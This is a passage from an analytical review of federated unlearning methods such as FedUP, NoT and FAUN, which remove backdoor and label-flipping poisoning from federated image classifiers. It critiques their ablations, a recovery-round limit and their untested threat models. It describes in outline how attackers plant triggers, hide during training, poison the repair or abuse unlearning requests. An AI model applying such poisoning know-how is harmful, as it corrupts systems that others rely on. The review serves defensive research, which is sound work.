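| Label flipping, Fashion-MNIST, non-IID | 2 of 5 | 54% → 20% | 21% | 83% → 82% | 2 | 19 |
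| Backdoor, CIFAR-10, IID | 9 of 20 | 93% → 3% | 2% | 75% → 74% | 3 | 37 |
| Backdoor, CIFAR-10, non-IID | 9 of 20 | 90% → 3% | 2% | 73% → 71% | 2 | 47 |

In all 30 settings, the attack's success rate ended within 2 percentage points of the rate for a model retrained without the malicious data. Test accuracy never fell by more than 2 points. On IID Fashion-MNIST it rose by up to 4 points, presumably because the false labels had been lowering it. Recovery took one to four rounds, compared with 19 to 75 for retraining.

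FedUP clearly repaired these models, but it is harder to say whether it found the poisoned weights, because the repair involves three changes: the attackers leave, some weights become zero, and the benign clients keep training. Romandini and colleagues report the attack's success only after all three changes.

### Three ablations

An ablation removes or replaces one part of a method to see what that part contributes. Romandini and colleagues ran three ablations with the backdoor and followed each with ten recovery rounds.

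In the first, the server excluded the attackers but zeroed nothing. The backdoor weakened at first, especially with non-IID data, but it was still present after ten rounds. This gradual loss is called natural forgetting, and it is evidently too slow to explain why FedUP needs only a few rounds. Romandini's thesis notes that even an ordinary client's influence fades very slowly when the other clients have similar data.

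In the second control, the server zeroed the same percentage of weights but chose them at random. This removed more of the backdoor than exclusion alone, but not all of it, so the choice of weights matters. However, FedUP favours large weights, so it may disrupt the network more than zeroing the same number at random. If a layer's weights followed a normal distribution, the largest 10% would account for 44% of their total squared size, while a random 10% would account for 10%. A fairer control would zero random weights of the same sizes as the ones FedUP selects.

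In the third experiment, the server zeroed the weights that were largest in the malicious models, without comparing them with those in the benign models. This eliminated the backdoor, but test accuracy took 8 to 10 rounds to recover and sometimes never fully recovered. All clients start a round from the same global model, so the largest weights in the malicious models are mostly the largest in the benign models too, and removing them damages the whole network.

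If a server can erase the backdoor without measuring divergence, as in the third ablation, then erasing it with FedUP doesn't prove that divergence located it. Divergence seems to help mainly by identifying which large weights the server can remove with little harm to benign clients. Romandini and colleagues did not try the reverse ablation, in which the server ranks weights by divergence alone.

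### What zeroing does to a contested weight

The one-weight example suggests that the zeroed weights may have contained more than poison. With six attackers among 20 clients, the contested weight settles at 0.4, while the benign clients' best value is 1. Once the attackers leave, benign training moves the weight towards 1 without any zeroing. Zeroing the weight first moves it further from 1, and benign clients need five rounds to bring it back to 0.4.

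Zeroing the undefended weight at −0.95 would help far more, since it would save the benign clients about 670 rounds. But FedUP is much less likely to select that weight, because the gap between the groups is tiny. In this simple model, the ranking favours weights that would have recovered without being zeroed.

A real network has many interacting weights, and zeroing some of them forces the others to adjust. This seems closer to how Romandini and colleagues think their method works, since they describe pruning as a way to push the model out of its current configuration so that it forgets faster during recovery. If they are right, the zeroed weights don't have to contain the backdoor, as long as the backdoor depends on them.

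### Measuring the attack before recovery

Balordi, Stella and colleagues (2025), in *Tackling Federated Unlearning as a Parameter Estimation Problem*, came closer to a direct test. Federated unlearning means removing a client's influence from a trained model without retraining it from scratch. Their method scores each weight by comparing the curvature of the loss on the data to be forgotten with its curvature on all data:

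$$\text{score}_j = \left(\frac{\partial^2 L_{\text{forget}}/\partial w_j^2}{\partial^2 L_{\text{all}}/\partial w_j^2}\right)^2.$$

This score is higher for weights that matter to the attackers and to few others. In the one-weight example with 30% attackers, it is 1 for the contested weight with equal curvatures and about 11 for the undefended one. FedUP's score, by contrast, is higher for the contested weight.

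In a test on MNIST, one of five clients put a white square on its images and labelled them as nines. The server reset 40% of the weights to their initial random values. This cut the backdoor's success rate from 100% to 0.11% before any further training, and the model correctly classified 60% of images with the square. After one more pass of training, its accuracy on these images rose to 99%, and the backdoor's success rate was 0.31%.

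The result shows that resetting these weights disables the backdoor directly, while the network still partly works. But 40% is a large share of a network, and Balordi and colleagues did not compare it with resetting a random 40%. On CIFAR-10, in tests without a backdoor, the same procedure reduced accuracy to 10%, the same as guessing among ten classes. A low attack success rate alone would be little evidence of a targeted fix there, because a model that can only guess can't carry out the backdoor either.

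The method also requires the client being removed to measure curvature on its own data, which an attacker could refuse to do or falsify. It was slower than retraining in all the tests, and for ResNet-18, Balordi and colleagues estimate that it would save time only if retraining took more than about 113 passes over the data.

A server could make the same measurement for FedUP by zeroing the selected weights, changing nothing else, and testing the trigger before anyone trains again. It could then repeat the test with weights of equal size on which the groups agree. If the backdoor stopped working only when the first set was zeroed, there would be much stronger evidence that divergence helps locate poisoned weights.

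### Methods that erase attacks without locating them

*NoT* (Khalil, Brunswic and colleagues, 2025) showed that a server can remove a backdoor without searching for it. The server flips the sign of every weight in one early layer, usually the first. Later layers then receive features they were not trained to use, and the remaining clients train the network until it works again.

They tested this with ten clients and a vision transformer, a larger image network, on Caltech-101, a set of object photographs. One client had put a trigger on 80% of its images and labelled them "airplane". After the repair, the model's predictions matched that client's labels 15.6% of the time, compared with 15.7% for a retrained model. No step in the procedure depended on where the backdoor was.

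Romandini and colleagues reimplemented NoT and compared it with FedUP in their own backdoor tests. They report that both methods removed the backdoor, though they give no attack figures for NoT. FedUP recovered in 1 to 3 rounds. NoT took 5 to 15 rounds with IID data and 12 to 20 with non-IID data, and often still had slightly lower accuracy. This difference is better evidence for FedUP's ranking than the success rate, because it suggests that the selected weights matter less to benign clients than an entire first layer does, although that is an easy standard to beat.

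Newer recovery methods show the same pattern. In *Adversarial Update-Based Federated Unlearning for Poisoned Model Recovery* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026), the server saves and averages the attackers' last ten rounds of updates. It then uses a small clean dataset to make this average as harmful as possible, and subtracts the result from the model over several rounds while benign clients train. In a test with ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, the backdoor's success rate fell from 88.2% to 1.3%, and accuracy rose slightly.

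The printed formula subtracts the attackers' gradients. Ordinary training also subtracts gradients, so this step would reverse the attack only if the saved updates are changes in the weights rather than gradients.

Zhao and colleagues also compared their method, FAUN, with three older ones on MNIST, with 6 attackers among 20 clients.

| Method | Backdoor success | Accuracy | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
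| FAUN | 0.5% | 97.3% | 124 s |
| FedRecover | 0.5% | 90.4% | 744 s |
| FedEraser | 1.1% | 91.8% | 490 s |
| Crab | 0.8% | 93.7% | 338 s |
| Retraining | 0.3% | 97.8% | 406 s |

All five methods nearly eliminated the backdoor. They differed mainly in how much accuracy they preserved and how long they took. Two of the older methods took longer than retraining.

Methods that select weights differ in which ones they choose. FedUP targets large, influential weights. Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Federated Unlearning via the Lens of Memorization*, reset redundant weights, which they identify as holding most of what a network has memorised about individual examples. Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Dual-Phase Federated Deep Unlearning via Weight-Aware Rollback and Reconstruction*, restore earlier values for the weights that a client changed most, then use a second network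 to clean the rest. The last two methods address privacy rather than poisoning, but they suggest that traces of a client can remain outside the highest-ranked weights.

### A wrongly accused client

Romandini and colleagues ran their false-alarm test on a benign client in the backdoor federations with 4 attackers among 10 clients and 9 among 20. They apparently left the real attackers in place. The table shows accuracy before and after the removal.

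| Data | Clients | Test images | The accused client's images | Recovery rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IID | 10 | 76% → 76% | 99% → 86% | 2 |
| IID | 20 | 75% → 74% | 98% → 83% | 3 |
| Non-IID | 10 | 75% → 74% | 91% → 80% | 2 |
| Non-IID | 20 | 75% → 73% | 87% → 82% | 5 |

Wrongly accusing one client of poisoning did little damage to overall accuracy. This is reassuring for clients whose data resemble everyone else's, because the model can learn the same things from the remaining clients. It is less reassuring for a client such as a specialist hospital, whose knowledge nobody else in the federation has.

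After the repair, the model was still more accurate on the accused client's images than on test images, by 10 points in the first row. Romandini and colleagues consider this gap desirable because the client's data were valid, but it also means that removing the most divergent weights doesn't remove everything a client contributed.

Attackers' contributions may disappear more completely than ordinary clients' because the remaining clients' data contradict them. Khalil and colleagues' results fit this explanation. When they excluded an ordinary client and let the others continue training, the vision transformer was still 94% accurate on that client's images, 46 points above a retrained model. When they excluded the client with the backdoor, the model agreed with its labels only 7.5 points more often than a retrained model did. After continued training, the false labels had much less influence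 left than the correct ones, even though no weights had been removed.

FedUP can remove more of a benign client's influence if it zeroes more weights. In a test without attackers, ten clients trained a small network on IID data from CIFAR-10, and the server zeroed 30% of the weights to remove one client's influence. Accuracy on that client's images fell from 74% to 56%, matching accuracy on test images, and recovery took three rounds. FedEraser, which reconstructs the model from stored updates, reached the same accuracy after 20 rounds. NoT reached only 50% on both sets of images in 20 rounds.

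FedEraser needed 54 megabytes of storage, compared with 2.7 for FedUP and 0.2 for NoT. Its speed depends on the setting. The survey *Federated Unlearning in Edge Networks* (2026) reports a speedup of up to four times over retraining, but Khalil and colleagues found that it took about as long as retraining. In their tests, the client being removed had taken part since the first round, so there was no earlier clean model to return to.

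### The proposed limit on recovery rounds

Retraining time and the share of removed weights might together predict how long recovery takes. Romandini and colleagues propose the limit

$$R_{\text{recovery}} \le \lceil R_{\text{retrain}} \times P \rceil,$$

where $P$ is the share of weights removed and the brackets mean rounding up. For the IID backdoor with nine attackers among 20 clients, retraining took 37 rounds and the server removed 12% of the weights. The limit is 4.44 rounded up, or 5 rounds, and recovery took 3.

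The paper states that the limit holds in every case, but its results contain an exception. For label flipping on non-IID CIFAR-10 data, with six attackers among 20 clients, retraining took 75 rounds and the server removed 3% of the weights. The limit is therefore 3% of 75, or 2.25, which rounds up to 3 rounds, but recovery took 4. Rounding in the published percentage can't explain this, because a limit of 4 would require removing more than 4% of the weights.

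The other 29 results are within the limit, though nine of the 15 non-IID ones reach it exactly. With IID data, recovery always finished at least one round before the limit. The test with a wrongly accused client also exceeds the limit if the figures from the matching backdoor setting apply to it. With those figures, the limit for 20 clients with non-IID data is 2 rounds (47 × 3%, rounded up), and recovery took 5.

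Romandini's thesis reports an earlier version of the experiments. Its 20 results include the same exception and two others, but it doesn't propose the limit. Several non-IID results are identical in the thesis and the paper, although the thesis lists a Dirichlet parameter of 0.5 and the paper lists 1. One Fashion-MNIST result also has the same accuracies and round counts in both, but the thesis lists 15% of the weights as removed by the server and the paper lists 10%.

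Even with more accurate data, the formula would still imply that a server that removes almost nothing should recover almost immediately, because the limit falls to one round as the share of removed weights approaches zero. But in the first ablation, the backdoor was still present ten rounds after the server had excluded the attackers and removed no weights. Romandini and colleagues also say that removing too few weights can leave poison behind and prolong recovery. The formula is better treated as a rough guide to repairing lost accuracy when the server has removed enough weights.

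### Attacks on the repair

A repair that relies on further training gives attackers another opportunity to interfere with the model. In *Poisoning Attacks and Defenses to Federated Unlearning*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2025) studied malicious clients that behave normally during the original training, so the server has no reason to exclude them. During the repair, they send updates designed to keep the new model close to the poisoned one.

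In a test on MNIST, the server had removed the original attackers, but a fifth of the remaining 80 clients were malicious. After FedRecover repaired the model using plain averaging, the backdoor still worked on 98% of triggered images. It worked on 2–3% when the server instead used the median or a trimmed mean, which discards extreme values. Wang and colleagues also propose a defence that estimates clients' updates from stored ones and checks whether the estimates fit each client's past behaviour. With this defence, the backdoor worked on 1% or less of triggered images even with plain averaging, but the stored history needed up to 200 gigabytes of storage.

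FedUP's recovery rounds are ordinary training rounds, so clients that had hidden their intentions could poison the model again. Recovery takes only two or three rounds, which gives them less time than a full reconstruction would, but Romandini and colleagues didn't test this. They do limit how often the server may run the repair, for example to once every ten rounds, so that attackers can't disrupt training by triggering it repeatedly. Poison from newly detected attackers may therefore remain in the model until the next permitted repair.

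Requests to forget data can be attacks too. *BadFU* (2025) describes a client that trains on backdoor examples and on examples that hide the backdoor's effect. The client later asks the server to forget the hiding examples, which activates the backdoor. *FedMUA*, by Chen, Lin and colleagues, also studies malicious unlearning requests. In FedUP, the server starts removal after detecting attackers, so clients can't request it, but malicious clients could still try to make a detector accuse benign ones.

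### Conditions not yet tested

In FedUP's tests, at least 30% of clients were malicious. Romandini and colleagues chose that minimum because they considered it necessary for a successful attack, but other researchers have planted backdoors with one malicious client in 20. With so few attackers, the malicious average would come from one or two clients and be noisier. A small group can succeed only where benign clients' updates do little to counteract the attack, and in those cases divergence is least informative once the attack has finished.

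The attackers also made no attempt to evade the ranking, which uses updates from a single round. If they sent ordinary updates in that round, the server would have little to compare. The same problem can arise even if attackers don't intend to deceive the server. Nguyen and Pham (2026) point out in *Not All Retained Clients Are Equal* that a client's contributions during critical periods of training can have lasting effects. Attackers who changed a weight early and then stopped pushing it would leave no gap in the final round.

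The largest network in the tests was ResNet-18, and every task was image classification, so the results may not apply to language models. No independent replication of FedUP appears to have been published by early December 2026. *Pruning Based Federated Unlearning for Poisoning Attack Recovery*, a master's thesis from King Fahd University of Petroleum and Minerals, also combines pruning with unlearning. However, its method removes parts of the network before training starts, so it doesn't test whether divergence can locate poison.
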